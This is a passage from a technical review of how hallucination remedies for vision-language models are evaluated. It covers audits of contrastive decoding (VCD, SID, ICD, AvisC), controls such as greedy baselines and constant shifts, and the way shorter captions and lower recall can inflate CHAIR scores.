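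| Difficulty | Short answers | Medium answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 4.0 points (120) | 11.7 points (192) | 15.7 points (1,435) |
| Hard | 4.3 points (198) | 6.0 points (480) | 9.4 points (3,971) |

The gain grows with answer length in both rows, but not proportionally. On problems of medium difficulty, it rose by 7.7 points between answers of 120 and 192 tokens, then by only 4.0 points over the next 1,243 tokens, although dilution should increase far more over the second interval.

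The original model also received none of the additional training, which focused on reasoning and could have improved long solutions by itself. Comparing PVM at each length with the module that had the same training but no access to the image would show how much of the growing gain comes from renewed access to the image.

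## Control experiments on contrastive decoding

Contrastive decoding subtracts one prediction from another, but it also discards unlikely words through its plausibility constraint and can change how often the model answers "yes" to yes/no questions. Either side effect could raise a benchmark score without making the model use the image better. Researchers have therefore run controls that keep a side effect but omit the subtraction, and have measured how the subtraction itself affects objects that are and aren't in the image.

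### More "yes" answers

In an audit presented at NeurIPS 2025, Yin and colleagues ran VCD and SID on LLaVA-1.5 with greedy decoding. They recorded how often the model answered "yes" and how often it was right. The POPE questions used photographs from either MSCOCO or GQA.

| | Greedy decoding | VCD | SID |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSCOCO random, accuracy | 87.1% | 88.6% | 87.9% |
| MSCOCO random, "yes" answers | 39.2% | 46.4% | 42.3% |
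| GQA adversarial, accuracy | 80.9% | 78.0% | 79.9% |
| GQA adversarial, "yes" answers | 54.0% | 63.3% | 57.8% |

The correct answer is "yes" half the time. On the MSCOCO questions, the ordinary model answered "yes" too rarely, so pushing it towards "yes" improved its accuracy. On the GQA questions, it already answered "yes" too often, and the same push made it less accurate.

From accuracy A and the share Y of "yes" answers, we can work out how many present objects the model found (the true positive rate) and how many absent ones it accepted (the false positive rate):

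$$\text{TPR} = A + Y - 0.5, \qquad \text{FPR} = Y - A + 0.5$$

On the MSCOCO questions, VCD raised the true positive rate from 76.3% to 85.0% and the false positive rate from 2.1% to 7.8%. Accuracy improved even though the model hallucinated more than three times as often. On the GQA questions, the false positive rate rose from 23.1% to 35.3%.

The push comes from the reference branch. When LLaVA-1.5 saw only VCD's noisy version of the MSCOCO pictures, it answered "yes" 28.2% of the time and was right 76.7% of the time. Its false positive rate was then 1.5%, lower than with the clear pictures. The noise made the model overlook objects, and subtracting a preference for "no" favours "yes". This contradicts the premise of VCD, at least for one-word answers. (The figures that Yin and colleagues print for SID's reference branch, 79.0% accuracy with 23.6% "yes" answers, cannot both be right, because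 a model that answers "yes" so rarely can be right at most 73.6% of the time.)

They also give an example in which LLaVA-1.5, asked how many uncut fruits a picture showed, wrongly answered four. As they added noise, the answer fell to three, then two, then zero. VCD left the wrong answer unchanged.

Results from newer models fit this account. In Cho and Kim's tests on the random MSCOCO questions, Qwen2.5-VL with greedy decoding identified only about 68% of the objects that were present and almost never identified an absent object as present. VCD raised its accuracy from 84.1% to 84.6%, and SID raised it to 86.9%. InternVL3 already identified about 92% of the present objects with greedy decoding, and both methods lowered its accuracy from 94.5% to 93.0%.

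### Two sham remedies

If more "yes" answers explain the gains, a crude way of producing them should work equally well. Yin and colleagues tried two methods that give the model no new information about the picture. One adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the question. The other changes the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" differ by less than a threshold τ. If these are the only two answers and τ is 0.2, the answer is "yes" whenever the probability of "yes" exceeds 40%.

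The table shows LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on MSCOCO questions with greedy decoding.

| Method | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 87.1% | 85.8% | 83.6% |
| VCD | 88.6% | 86.2% | 81.9% |
| SID | 87.9% | 85.1% | 82.3% |
| Added prompt | 87.6% | 86.2% | 83.7% |
| Forced "yes" in close cases | 89.6% | 87.3% | 83.6% |

Forcing "yes" in close cases beat both contrastive methods on all three sets, but it also reproduced their failures. On the adversarial questions from a third collection, A-OKVQA, the ordinary model already answered "yes" 54.9% of the time, and accuracy fell from 78.8% to 75.5% with VCD and to 75.0% with the forced "yes".

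Lowering the threshold for "yes" can improve a model that answers "no" too readily, so the higher accuracy is real. But the gain comes from calibration, and a method that runs the model twice ought to do better than a fixed rule that needs only one run.

### The plausibility constraint alone

Many trials of contrastive decoding sample the answers, which puts the ordinary model at a disadvantage. Suppose a model gives its preferred answer to a yes-or-no question a probability of 80%, and that answer is correct 80% of the time. Greedy decoding always picks the preferred answer, so it is right 80% of the time. Sampling sometimes picks the other answer, which is correct only 20% of the time, so its accuracy falls to 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%. *Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering* (2026) compares greedy decoding with top-p sampling on POPE in four models. Greedy decoding was more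 accurate in all of them, with gains ranging from 2.4 points in Shikra to 16.2 in MiniGPT-4.

The plausibility constraint recovers some of this loss. In the cell phone example, the wrong answer had a probability of 8.8%, just low enough for the constraint to remove it at the usual β of 0.1. If the probabilities had been 20% and 80%, both answers would have remained.

Yin and colleagues applied the constraint to ordinary sampling without the subtraction. On the GQA questions, this raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy by 1.2 to 1.6 points, while VCD, which includes the constraint, raised it by 1.3 to 2.8. They conclude that the constraint accounts for nearly all of VCD's gain, but on the random MSCOCO questions it accounts for less than half. Accuracy there was 83.6% with sampling, 85.4% with the constraint added and 87.8% with VCD. The rest of VCD's gain came with a rise in "yes" answers from 39.8%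 to 46.4%, so the constraint and the shift toward "yes" together explain the gain better than the constraint alone.

With the smaller LLaVA-1.5, ICD's accuracy, F1 and share of "yes" answers are identical to those of the constraint alone in all six sets of MSCOCO and A-OKVQA questions. Either the subtraction had no net effect or the tables contain the same results twice.

### The shift on individual questions

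An overall rise in "yes" answers could still hide some useful corrections. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, checked for these by measuring the effect of the subtraction on each of 9,000 POPE questions about MSCOCO images. Their measure for LLaVA-1.5 is the margin m, the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no". The shift is the difference between the margins in the normal and reference branches:

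$$\Delta = m_{\text{normal}} - m_{\text{reference}}$$

Contrastive decoding adds aΔ to the normal margin, so a positive shift favours "yes".

They took the questions the model had answered "yes", 3,453 correctly and about 260 wrongly. A useful subtraction should shift the wrong answers towards "no", or at least shift them less towards "yes" than the correct ones. The AUC in the table is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a lower shift towards "yes" than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is chance.

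| Method | AUC | Mean shift, wrong answers | Mean shift, correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | 0.523 | +3.32 | +3.60 |
| ICD | 0.639 | −0.17 | −0.06 |
| SID | 0.691 | +1.61 | +3.11 |

VCD's confidence interval, 0.49 to 0.55, includes chance, and VCD pushed 96.5% of the hallucinated answers further towards "yes". To check that the test was sensitive enough, Bendre and colleagues built an artificial shift that does target absent objects, and this shift scored about 0.89. They then mixed small amounts of it into VCD's shift, which had an average size of 3.64. The test could detect an added component as small as 0.15.

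The model had the information it needed, since a simple classifier trained on its internal vectors could tell present objects from absent ones by layer 8, with an AUC of 0.958. However, the reference branch retains much of the same information, so subtracting that branch's output can remove it. ICD's reference branch receives the undamaged image, and a classifier on that branch reached an AUC of 0.940.

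Bendre and colleagues also dismiss SID's higher AUC, because SID pushed both correct and wrong answers towards "yes", only pushing the wrong ones less. This seems too strict, because correct answers gained 1.5 more than wrong ones, and that difference is useful even though it comes with an unhelpful push towards "yes". The shared push matters on POPE, where "yes" competes only with "no", but in a caption object words compete with each other, so an increase shared by all of them cancels out.

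The test also leaves out the questions the model answered with "no". These include questions about 1,047 objects it overlooked, about four times as many as it hallucinated.

### A constant instead of a contrast

Bendre and colleagues ran another control on all 9,000 questions. They replaced the shift with a single number that was the same for every question and so could not carry information about any picture.

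| Method | Accuracy with its own shifts | Accuracy with its average shift for every question |
|---|---|---|
| VCD | 85.0% | 86.5% |
| ICD | 85.0% | 84.9% |
| SID | 85.9% | 86.4% |

Greedy decoding without any shift scored 85.5%. VCD and SID vary the shift from question to question, which made their answers less accurate than the same shift on every question would have. The best constant shift scored 86.9%, more than any of the three methods. Bendre and colleagues chose it using the same questions it was scored on, which gives it a slight advantage that constants set to each method's average shift don't have.

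### Greedy decoding and random noise in captions

Bendre and colleagues then had three models describe 500 MSCOCO images, with a limit of 1,024 tokens. Each cell gives CHAIR-s, then CHAIR-i, in percent. VCD and SID used the plausibility constraint with β = 0.1, so the row for the constraint alone gives results for the same procedure without the subtraction.

| Method | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL3 |
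|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4 / 17.3 | 31.2 / 10.4 | 33.5 / 9.1 |
| VCD | 57.2 / 17.4 | 28.8 / 8.9 | 33.5 / 9.5 |
| SID | 51.8 / 15.0 | 29.6 / 9.9 | 33.2 / 9.3 |
| Constraint alone | 53.4 / 16.3 | 23.5 / 7.5 | 29.7 / 8.4 |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0 / 13.9 | 22.8 / 7.3 | 29.4 / 8.1 |

Greedy decoding had the lowest scores in all three models, and it needs only one run. In Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, the constraint worked better without the subtraction. Only SID in LLaVA-1.5 improved on the constraint alone, by 1.6 points on CHAIR-s, or eight captions. Yin and colleagues likewise found that under greedy decoding, VCD raised LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR-s from 21.6% to 25.4%, and SID raised it to 24.9%.

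Both audits' claim that the constraint works by turning sampling into greedy decoding is less clear. Bendre and colleagues measured how many distinct tokens two answers share, on a scale from 0 to 1. In LLaVA-1.5, the similarity between sampled and greedy answers was 0.339 without the constraint and 0.405 with β at 0.1, and it reached 0.968 only with β at 1. At its usual setting, the constraint probably helps by removing occasional very unlikely words, while most of the text still differs from what greedy decoding would produce.

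They also replaced the subtraction with random noise of the same average and spread, but kept the constraint. In LLaVA-1.5, CHAIR-s was 51.4% with noise matched to VCD and 57.2% with VCD itself. For SID, the scores were almost equal, at 51.5% with matched noise and 51.8% with SID itself.

The noise matched to VCD was small, with a standard deviation of 0.38 in the logits, so this control should behave much like the constraint alone, but it scored 2.0 points lower. Random noise should not be expected to reduce hallucination, so gaps of about two points on this test, including SID's 1.6-point lead over the constraint, may be due to chance or to some other difference between the runs.

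### Adjustments to candidate words

Bendre and colleagues recorded how much the subtraction raised or lowered the scores of object names in captions. In LLaVA-1.5, VCD had raised the scores of 66.5% of the hallucinated objects that appeared in the text and 61.1% of the real ones. These figures may overstate the harm, because a word is more likely to appear if the subtraction has raised its score, and the count leaves out the words that VCD suppressed.

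A second count avoids this problem by including every object among the ten highest-scoring candidates at each step, whether or not the model chose it. The table gives the average adjustment for real objects minus the average for hallucinated ones, so a positive value means the adjustment favours real objects.

| Method | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | +0.05 | −0.08 | −0.01 |
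| ICD | 0.00 | +0.01 | −0.05 |
| SID | +0.70 | +0.34 | +0.66 |

Bendre and colleagues conclude from these data that the adjustment does not distinguish real from hallucinated objects, because it usually shifts both in the same direction. But the choice between two words depends on the difference between their adjustments. With SID, that difference favoured real objects in all three models, while with VCD and ICD it was almost zero.

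### CONCOR's margin

CONCOR, the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, measures this relative change under more controlled conditions. The model receives one of 2,000 MSCOCO photographs and must choose which one of five objects is visible. In one example, the right answer is a backpack, and the false options are a person, who appears in 90% of MSCOCO images with a backpack; a dining table, which fits the other objects in the picture; a zebra, which does not fit them; and a sink, chosen at random.

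The model answers with one of five letters, and Chen and colleagues read the logits of all five at that position, before the constraint removes any candidate. Every option therefore follows the same text, and a general preference for "yes" cannot affect the result. They ask each question five times so every object appears once under each letter.

For each option w, let Δ_w be its normal logit minus its logit in the reference branch. The contrastive grounding margin for the grounded object g and a hallucinated one h is

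$$\text{CGM}(g,h) = \Delta_g - \Delta_h$$

This quantity determined whether the contrast helped in the example of the leash and the frisbee. A positive value favours the grounded object. For a whole question, Chen and colleagues average the quantity over the false options.

Besides VCD, ICD and SID, they tested AvisC. Its reference branch keeps only the image tokens that receive unusually high attention and sets the rest to zero, on the assumption that these tokens attract attention without being informative. The results for LLaVA-1.5 were:

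| Method | Mean margin | Questions with a positive margin | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | | | | | 71.1% |
| VCD | −0.03 | 41.6% | 62 | 100 | 69.2% |
| ICD | 0.39 | 93.6% | 135 | 8 | 77.5% |
| SID | 1.28 | 74.7% | 288 | 81 | 81.5% |
| AvisC | 3.25 | 98.3% | 255 | 15 | 83.1% |

VCD again showed no useful signal. AvisC raised the logits of all the options, but the correct one most. ICD made small adjustments that were nearly always in the right direction, while SID made larger ones, about a quarter of which were in the wrong direction.

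The methods ranked in the same order by mean margin when Chen and colleagues removed 10% or 20% of the object annotations, and when they used photographs from two other collections. The ranking was less stable across models. ICD reduced accuracy from 47.2% to 41.7% in the smaller InstructBLIP and from 21.8% to 12.8% in the larger one. AvisC and SID had higher mean margins than the other two methods in all four models.

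### Stronger contrast

The contrast weight a multiplies the margin, so raising a should help a method whose adjustments are reliable and harm one whose adjustments are often in the wrong direction. Chen and colleagues tested this in LLaVA-1.5 by raising a from 1 to 3.

| Method | Accuracy with a = 1 | Accuracy with a = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| VCD | 69.2% | 63.3% |
| ICD | 77.5% | 83.2% |
| SID | 81.5% | 77.2% |
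| AvisC | 83.1% | 87.2% |

SID did better than ICD at the usual strength but worse at the higher one, so a researcher who tests only one strength could rank the two methods wrongly. SID has a larger average margin, but it also makes larger mistakes. On the questions where it introduced an error, SID moved the margin against the correct object by an average of 2.28, compared with 0.35 for ICD and 0.81 for AvisC.

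### The missing greedy baseline

Chen and colleagues also tested the four methods on 9,000 POPE questions with LLaVA-1.5:

| Method | True positives | False positives | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 74.36% | 8.11% | 83.12% |
| VCD | 76.64% | 10.36% | 83.14% |
| ICD | 72.91% | 7.02% | 82.94% |
| SID | 78.31% | 8.91% | 84.70% |
| AvisC | 76.02% | 7.04% | 84.49% |

VCD and SID recognised more of the objects in the image but also accepted more that were absent. Only AvisC both recognised more present objects and accepted fewer absent ones, which Chen and colleagues regard as genuine suppression of hallucinations. SID still had the highest accuracy, so a method can score well on accuracy even if it mainly produces more "yes" answers.

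But the ordinary model's answers were sampled at random, and the plausibility constraint alone can produce the same pattern as AvisC. Yin and colleagues' figures imply that the constraint raised true positives from 73.4% to 75.2% and lowered false positives from 9.3% to 7.6% over the three sets of MSCOCO questions. Chen and colleagues do not state whether they used the constraint in this comparison. In Bendre and colleagues' tests, plain greedy decoding found 76.7% of the present objects and accepted 5.7% of the absent ones, which is better than AvisC on both counts.

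The multiple-choice results have a similar weakness, even without the constraint. If a reference branch contains so little information that it gives all five options the same score, subtracting it with a = 1 only doubles the differences between the normal logits. If the correct option led its only serious rival by 1, its probability under sampling would rise from 73% to 88%, but greedy decoding would have chosen it even without the subtraction. The margin would also be positive, because it would equal the correct option's original lead.

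Some of AvisC's and SID's gains could therefore come from less random answers, and a stronger contrast would increase that effect. Repeating the test on the same questions with greedy decoding would show how many errors the methods themselves correct. VCD's loss of accuracy is harder to attribute to this effect, since less random answers should have helped VCD too.

### Whether all the gains are spurious

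Yin and colleagues claim that the gains from contrastive decoding are unrelated to reducing hallucination, and Bendre and colleagues reach much the same conclusion. The case is strong for VCD. It increased false "yes" answers in two of the audits, its shift could not separate hallucinated from correct answers, and it gave worse captions than the constraint alone. The VCD, SID and AvisC teams do not appear to have published replies.

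SID's adjustments favour real objects, both among caption candidates and in CONCOR, so the broader claim goes too far. But the audits show that this signal is not reliable enough to make SID better than greedy decoding in captions. Neither Yin and colleagues nor Bendre and colleagues tested AvisC.

The control experiments also did not cover later designs such as CRoPS and HalTrapper. HalTrapper lowered LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR-s well below a greedy baseline, so a less random choice of words cannot explain its gain. CRoPS, even with sampling, also scored well below the usual greedy score for that model. Both methods would still need the other controls.

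A good margin at one position also doesn't guarantee good descriptions. AvisC had the best margins in CONCOR, but when LLaVA-1.5 described the AMBER images, 48.0% of its descriptions contained a hallucination with AvisC, compared with 46.4% without any remedy. SID lowered the share to 39.0% and ICD to 40.2%, but these comparisons again used a sampled baseline. Chen and colleagues attribute AvisC's result partly to changes in the preceding text, which CONCOR deliberately holds constant.

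The idea behind the subtraction has some support in captions, but the signal is weak. In *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much each token's log probability changed when the image features were set to zero. In captions for 50 MSCOCO images, this difference identified hallucinated tokens with an AUC of 0.588. They report that it beat the model's uncertainty, which scored 0.380. But an AUC below 0.5 means the ranking is backwards, and reversing it would give 0.620, which is higher than 0.588.

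### Controls for a fair trial

The audits suggest several controls, each aimed at a different explanation for a better score:

| Control | Explanation that it tests |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding with and without the remedy | Sampling becomes less random |
| The constraint without the subtraction | Discarding unlikely words is enough |
| True and false positive rates | The model answers "yes" more often |
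| A constant shift on yes/no questions | The model only needed a different threshold |
| Random noise of the same size | The content of the subtraction is irrelevant |
| A count of correct answers that become wrong | The remedy changes answers indiscriminately |

For captions, a trial should also report object recall and length.

Some of these controls are already in use. *Dismantling Pathological Shortcuts* (2026) repeats its POPE and CHAIR tests with greedy decoding to rule out effects of sampling. *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) reports both accuracy and how unbalanced the "yes" answers are.

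Trials of the same named method are not always comparable. In Chen and colleagues' tests, ICD made LLaVA-1.5 answer "yes" slightly less often. In Zhao and colleagues' tests on POPE's adversarial questions, it made the same model answer "yes" more often, raising recall from 72.5% to 86.5% and lowering precision from 80.5% to 71.3%. The two groups must have implemented or configured the method differently.

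The method for reading the answers also needs to be the same. A vocabulary can contain several tokens for "yes" and "no", differing in capitals or spaces. In *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (2026), a program compared the scores of two such tokens that the model never chose. This made the model appear to answer "yes" to 76.0% of the adversarial questions, with a recall of 95.9% and a precision of only 63.1%.

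The same audit lists the baseline F1 scores that different papers report for the unmodified LLaVA-1.5 on POPE's adversarial questions. In six of these papers, the baseline ranges from 73.5 to 82.1. The two papers with the lowest baselines claim gains of 10.8 and 5.8 points, while the other four claim between 0.7 and 1.6. The method with the 5.8-point gain reached 80.8, which is lower than the baseline in three of the other papers.

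## Shorter captions and omitted objects as a source of apparent gains

A method can also lower CHAIR by making the model mention fewer objects, and neither greedy decoding nor a check on "yes" answers will reveal this. Hallucinated objects tend to come late in a caption, so a model that stops early leaves out the mentions most likely to be wrong. CHAIR then improves even though the model uses the image no better than before.

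### Cutting a caption in half

Suppose the annotations for a park scene list a dog, a person, a bench, a backpack and a frisbee. The model generates this caption: "A dog sits beside a person on a bench. The dog is looking up at the person. A backpack lies on the ground, and a bicycle leans against the bench. A car is parked nearby." The bicycle and the car are not in the picture. The table compares the whole caption with its first two sentences.

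| | Whole caption | First two sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 35 | 17 |
| Object mentions | 9 | 5 |
| Hallucinated mentions | 2 | 0 |
| CHAIR-i | 22% | 0% |
| CHAIR-s | 100% | 0% |
| Object recall | 80% | 60% |

CHAIR-i falls here because the late mentions are riskier than the early ones. CHAIR-s would fall even if every mention carried the same risk. If each of n mentions is hallucinated with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error is

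$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If p is 10%, this is 57% for eight mentions and 34% for four. *Does Object Grounding Really Reduce Hallucination of Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) also describes CHAIR-s as a poor measure for long captions, because it can hide large differences in how often models hallucinate.

### Fixed token limits

Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026), in *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, measured this problem in their own method. They looked for heads in LLaVA-1.5 whose attention to the image drops when the model names a hallucinated object. They then disabled candidate heads one at a time and kept the 32, of 1,024 in total, that most affected the probability of hallucinated words. Their method trains a small adjustment to these heads and lowers the scores of object words whenever the heads give less than 8% of their attention to the image.

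On 400 MSCOCO images, the method lowered CHAIR-s from 37.0% to 23.0% and CHAIR-i from 15.6% to 9.6%. But the average caption also shrank from 61.1 to 29.6 words, and object recall fell from 78% to 70%. The model learned to write shorter captions because its training used human MSCOCO captions, which are short, as the preferred responses.

The rule that responds to low image attention did not shorten captions when used alone. It lowered CHAIR-s to 31.0%, but its reduction of CHAIR-i to 14.1% was not significant. Most of the gain therefore came with the training that shortened the captions.

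Training the same number of randomly chosen heads gave no improvement, so the choice of heads matters. But the selected heads might mainly control when the model stops generating, and comparing CHAIR scores alone cannot rule that out.

Sandhu and colleagues then gave every method the same token limit. Each cell shows CHAIR-s and CHAIR-i in percent, followed by the average number of words.

| Limit | Ordinary model | VCD | Selected heads |
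|---|---|---|---|
| 64 tokens | 28.0 / 10.7 / 50 | 29.0 / 13.0 / 49 | 21.5 / 9.1 / 28 |
| 80 tokens | 36.5 / 13.8 / 61 | 38.5 / 14.8 / 60 | 23.0 / 9.6 / 30 |
| 128 tokens | 51.3 / 17.9 / 84 | 51.0 / 19.5 / 84 | 21.5 / 9.2 / 44 |

The ordinary model's column shows the same effect as the invented example, but in real captions. Under greedy decoding, the model's 64-token caption is the beginning of its 128-token caption, yet CHAIR-s is nearly half as high at 64 tokens.

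VCD raised CHAIR-i at all three limits. Its captions were about as long as the ordinary model's, so length does not explain the result.

For the method with selected heads, a fixed token limit does not make the two models' captions equally long. At 64 tokens, the ordinary model usually reached the limit after about 50 words, while the modified model typically stopped on its own after 28, so the ordinary model still had more opportunities to make mistakes.

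Sandhu and colleagues' method achieved a relative reduction in CHAIR-s of 23% at 64 tokens and 58% at 128. They suggest that the ordinary model relies less on the image as it writes more, and that their method prevents this. But the gap would also grow if the ordinary model kept adding objects it was likely to get wrong after the modified one had stopped. PAI's larger gain at longer limits, which seemed to support the fading-attention explanation, could have the same cause.

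Comparing different rows gives a closer match in length. With a 64-token limit, the ordinary model averaged 50 words and had a CHAIR-i of 10.7%. With a 128-token limit, the modified model averaged 44 words and had a CHAIR-i of 9.2%. The difference is only 1.5 points, compared with 8.7 when both models have a 128-token limit. This match is also imperfect, because the ordinary model's captions are cut off while the modified model's are mostly complete.

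### Precision bought with recall

*Visual Attention Never Fades* (Jung, Lee et al., 2025) compared the precision and object recall of several methods on LLaVA-1.5, repeating the test on five random samples of 500 MSCOCO images.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 84.7% | 79.5% | 82.0 |
| OPERA | 84.5% | 78.8% | 81.6 |
| VCD | 83.2% | 77.5% | 80.3 |
| Volcano | 87.6% | 77.8% | 82.4 |
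| PAI | 90.6% | 72.4% | 80.5 |
| SPARC | 87.7% | 80.0% | 83.7 |

PAI gained 5.9 points of precision and lost 7.0 points of recall. Volcano, in which the model revises its first answer, gained less precision and lost less recall. OPERA and VCD lost a little of both. SPARC, the method Jung and colleagues propose, strengthens only the image tokens that have just begun to receive more attention. It was the only method to improve recall, though by just half a point.

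They also suggest why PAI leaves objects out. In 3,000 captions, the pattern of attention over the image barely changed from one word to the next under uniform amplification. A model that keeps attending to the same regions will probably name fewer objects in the others. The nearly static attention agrees with the visual inertia that Gong and colleagues found under the same amplification.

*Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* (Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to six remedies in three models, with greedy decoding as the baseline. Methods that reduced hallucination usually also reduced recall. For example, CEI, which adds information to one layer of the decoder, lowered LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR-i from 14.8% to 9.5% but also lowered its recall from 79.6% to 68.6%. VCD and M3ID raised CHAIR-s in all three models.

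The M3ID result may not be a fair test of the method. Fazli and colleagues set its rate of forgetting to 0.2, ten times the value that worked best in Favero and colleagues' tests. If both papers use this rate in the same formula, the weight on the correction after 50 tokens would be about 22,000 instead of 1.7.

Their conclusion that current methods mostly make models more cautious is too broad for some of their own results. On AMBER, their earlier method CAAC, which calibrates attention by position and confidence, reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions containing a hallucination from 31.3% to 23.0%, while the share of real objects covered only fell from 48.7% to 48.3%. On MSCOCO, however, the same method lowered recall by 5.2 points.

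Recall figures show that a method reduced hallucination while leaving out more real objects, but not whether the tradeoff was worthwhile. To judge that, we need to know how much hallucination would have fallen if the unmodified model had mentioned fewer objects.

### Comparing models at equal length

Wei, Wang and colleagues, in *Toward a Stable, Fair, and Comprehensive Evaluation of Object Hallucination*, proposed a way to match length at NeurIPS 2024. They gave 12 models 25 different instructions for describing the same 256 MSCOCO images. For each instruction, they recorded the average length of the descriptions and their CHAIR scores. Both scores rose roughly in a straight line with length in all 12 models. The method, LeHaCE, fits that line:

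$$\text{CHAIR} = \beta \ell + \alpha$$

Here ℓ is the average number of words, and β is how much the score rises with each extra word. The fitted line gives an estimate of the score at any length within the observed range, without truncating any caption.

The ranking of two models can depend on the caption length chosen. At 20 words, InstructBLIP had a CHAIR-i of 2.4% and LLaVA 7.2%. At 80 words, they were almost equal, at 10.6% and 10.5%, because InstructBLIP's rate rose more than twice as fast with length.

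Wei and colleagues conclude that instructions affect hallucination only through length. The correlation cannot establish this, because instructions that produce longer descriptions usually also call for more detail, and the extra details may be harder to see. In the CONCOR experiment, a descriptive opening raised CHAIR-s even though the continuations were the same length.

The slope could still help test remedies. A method that prevents attention from fading should flatten the line, while one that improves recognition from the start should lower the whole line. Fitting the line reliably requires at least four or five instructions, so this would take more work than a single CHAIR test.

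### Comparing models at equal recall

*Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (Lee, 2026) matches recall instead. It covers four publicly available versions of LLaVA-1.5 already trained on pairs of preferred and rejected responses to reduce hallucination. The comparison would also work for training-free remedies.

The idea is to make the original model stop earlier until its recall equals that of the trained model. At every step, Lee adds a constant b to the logit of the token that ends the caption. Under greedy decoding, the model then stops at the first step where

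$$\ell_{\text{end}} + b \ge \max_{w \ne \text{end}} \ell_w$$

If the end token has a log probability of −4 at some point and the best other word has −0.5, adding a bias of 3.5 to the end token is enough to stop the caption there. The words before that point do not change. A single ordinary run therefore gives the captions for every positive bias, which can be used to plot a full curve of hallucination against recall.

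The table shows results on 500 MSCOCO images. The last two columns describe the original model when it stops early enough to match each trained model's recall.

| Model | Recall | CHAIR-i | Words | CHAIR-i, original stopped early | Words, original stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original LLaVA-1.5 | 80.5% | 14.4% | 90 | | |
| RLAIF-V | 68.4% | 3.4% | 93 | 7.7% | 52 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 65.1% | 3.9% | 78 | 6.3% | 48 |
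| CSR | 66.0% | 5.5% | 75 | 6.8% | 49 |
| HA-DPO | 76.2% | 12.1% | 84 | 10.6% | 67 |

RLAIF-V lowered CHAIR-i by 11.0 points, and early stopping alone achieved 6.7 of those points, or 61%. The share was 77% for CHAIR-DPO and 86% for CSR. On a second set of 500 images, the shares were 58%, 61% and 74%, respectively. RLAIF-V and CHAIR-DPO kept a clear advantage at equal recall in both sets. CSR's advantage was small, and Lee found no measurable advantage for HA-DPO.

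Matching length gives a very different result. Stopping the original model at the same number of words reproduced at most 24% of the gain, and none of it for RLAIF-V, because that model's captions are slightly longer than the original's. The two comparisons disagree because the trained models write long captions about few objects, and matching length does not detect the omitted objects. RLAIF-V named 2.2 kinds of object per caption, compared with 3.2 for the original, and used the remaining words on the same objects.

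Comparing models at equal recall is the better test of whether a model has become more accurate without leaving things out, but CHAIR-i can still fall because a caption repeats real objects. A caption that mentions a car five times and an absent handbag once has a CHAIR-i of 17%, even though one of the two kinds of object it names is absent. In the captions Lee evaluated, 57% to 65% of the object mentions were repeats. When Lee counted each kind of object only once, none of the four trained models had a significantly higher F1 than the original.

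Making the trained models write more restored few of the missing objects. Lee lowered the end token's logit in the three models with the largest loss of recall. They recovered only 2% to 9% of the loss before their captions began to reach the 512-token limit, and about 95% of the added mentions repeated objects already in the caption. A model can therefore lose recall without stopping early, so reporting caption length is not a substitute for reporting recall.

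### Earlier remedies and early stopping

Jung et al. and Fazli et al. used the same model, prompt and token limit as Lee, so we can roughly compare their results with the early-stopping curve. We interpolated the last column between the curve's points at 76.4% and 67.9% recall.

| Remedy | Recall | CHAIR-i | Early stopping at similar recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAI | 72.4% | 9.4% | about 9% |
| AFTER | 76.5% | 10.5% | about 11% |
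| CAAC | 74.4% | 12.1% | about 10% |
| CEI | 68.6% | 9.5% | about 8% |

AFTER edits the model's internal vectors with a component trained on AMBER. In these tests, the ordinary model's CHAIR-i was 0.4 to 0.9 points higher than in Lee's, so differences of about a point mean little. Still, PAI and AFTER did about as well as early stopping, and CAAC and CEI seem to have done worse. On this evidence, PAI's large drop in CHAIR does not show that amplified attention helped the model use the picture.

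Asking for a brief description is a simple alternative that works better than early stopping. When Lee asked the original model to describe the image "briefly" instead of "in detail", CHAIR-i fell from 14.4% to 11.5%, while recall fell only from 80.5% to 79.0%. A remedy that changes the model's internal computation should at least do better than changing one or two words in the prompt.

### The fixed list of objects

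Matching recall helps only with the 80 kinds of object that CHAIR usually counts. A model could improve its score by replacing a false handbag with a false lamp, because lamps are not on the list. Zhou and colleagues added human evaluation because the automatic list cannot cover everything in an image. *Seeing is Believing* (2024) had to build a separate list for photographs from another collection, Open Images, with 90 broad categories drawn from 600 narrower ones. *ALOHa* (2024) instead uses language models to assess hallucinated objects, aiming to work beyond a fixed list.

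CHAIR also ignores false statements about what is happening. *Hal-Eval* (2024) found that invented events made up a larger share of hallucinations as descriptions grew longer. A remedy that made a model write about events instead of adding more objects could improve the CHAIR score without making the description more truthful.

### Reporting the whole trade-off

Mañas, D'Oro and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding*, show how a trial can report more than a single point. Their method samples 30 possible next sentences, scores each one, keeps the best and repeats the process. The score is

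$$s = w\,r_{\text{precision}} + (1-w)\,r_{\text{recall}}$$

The first reward comes from a model trained to prefer descriptions without hallucinations. The second uses a separate object detector to estimate how many of the visible objects the text mentions. Changing w moves the output between caution and completeness. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5 on 5,000 MSCOCO images:

| Setting | CHAIR-i | CHAIR-s | Recall | Length |
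|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 15.1% | 48.9% | 81.3% | 90 |
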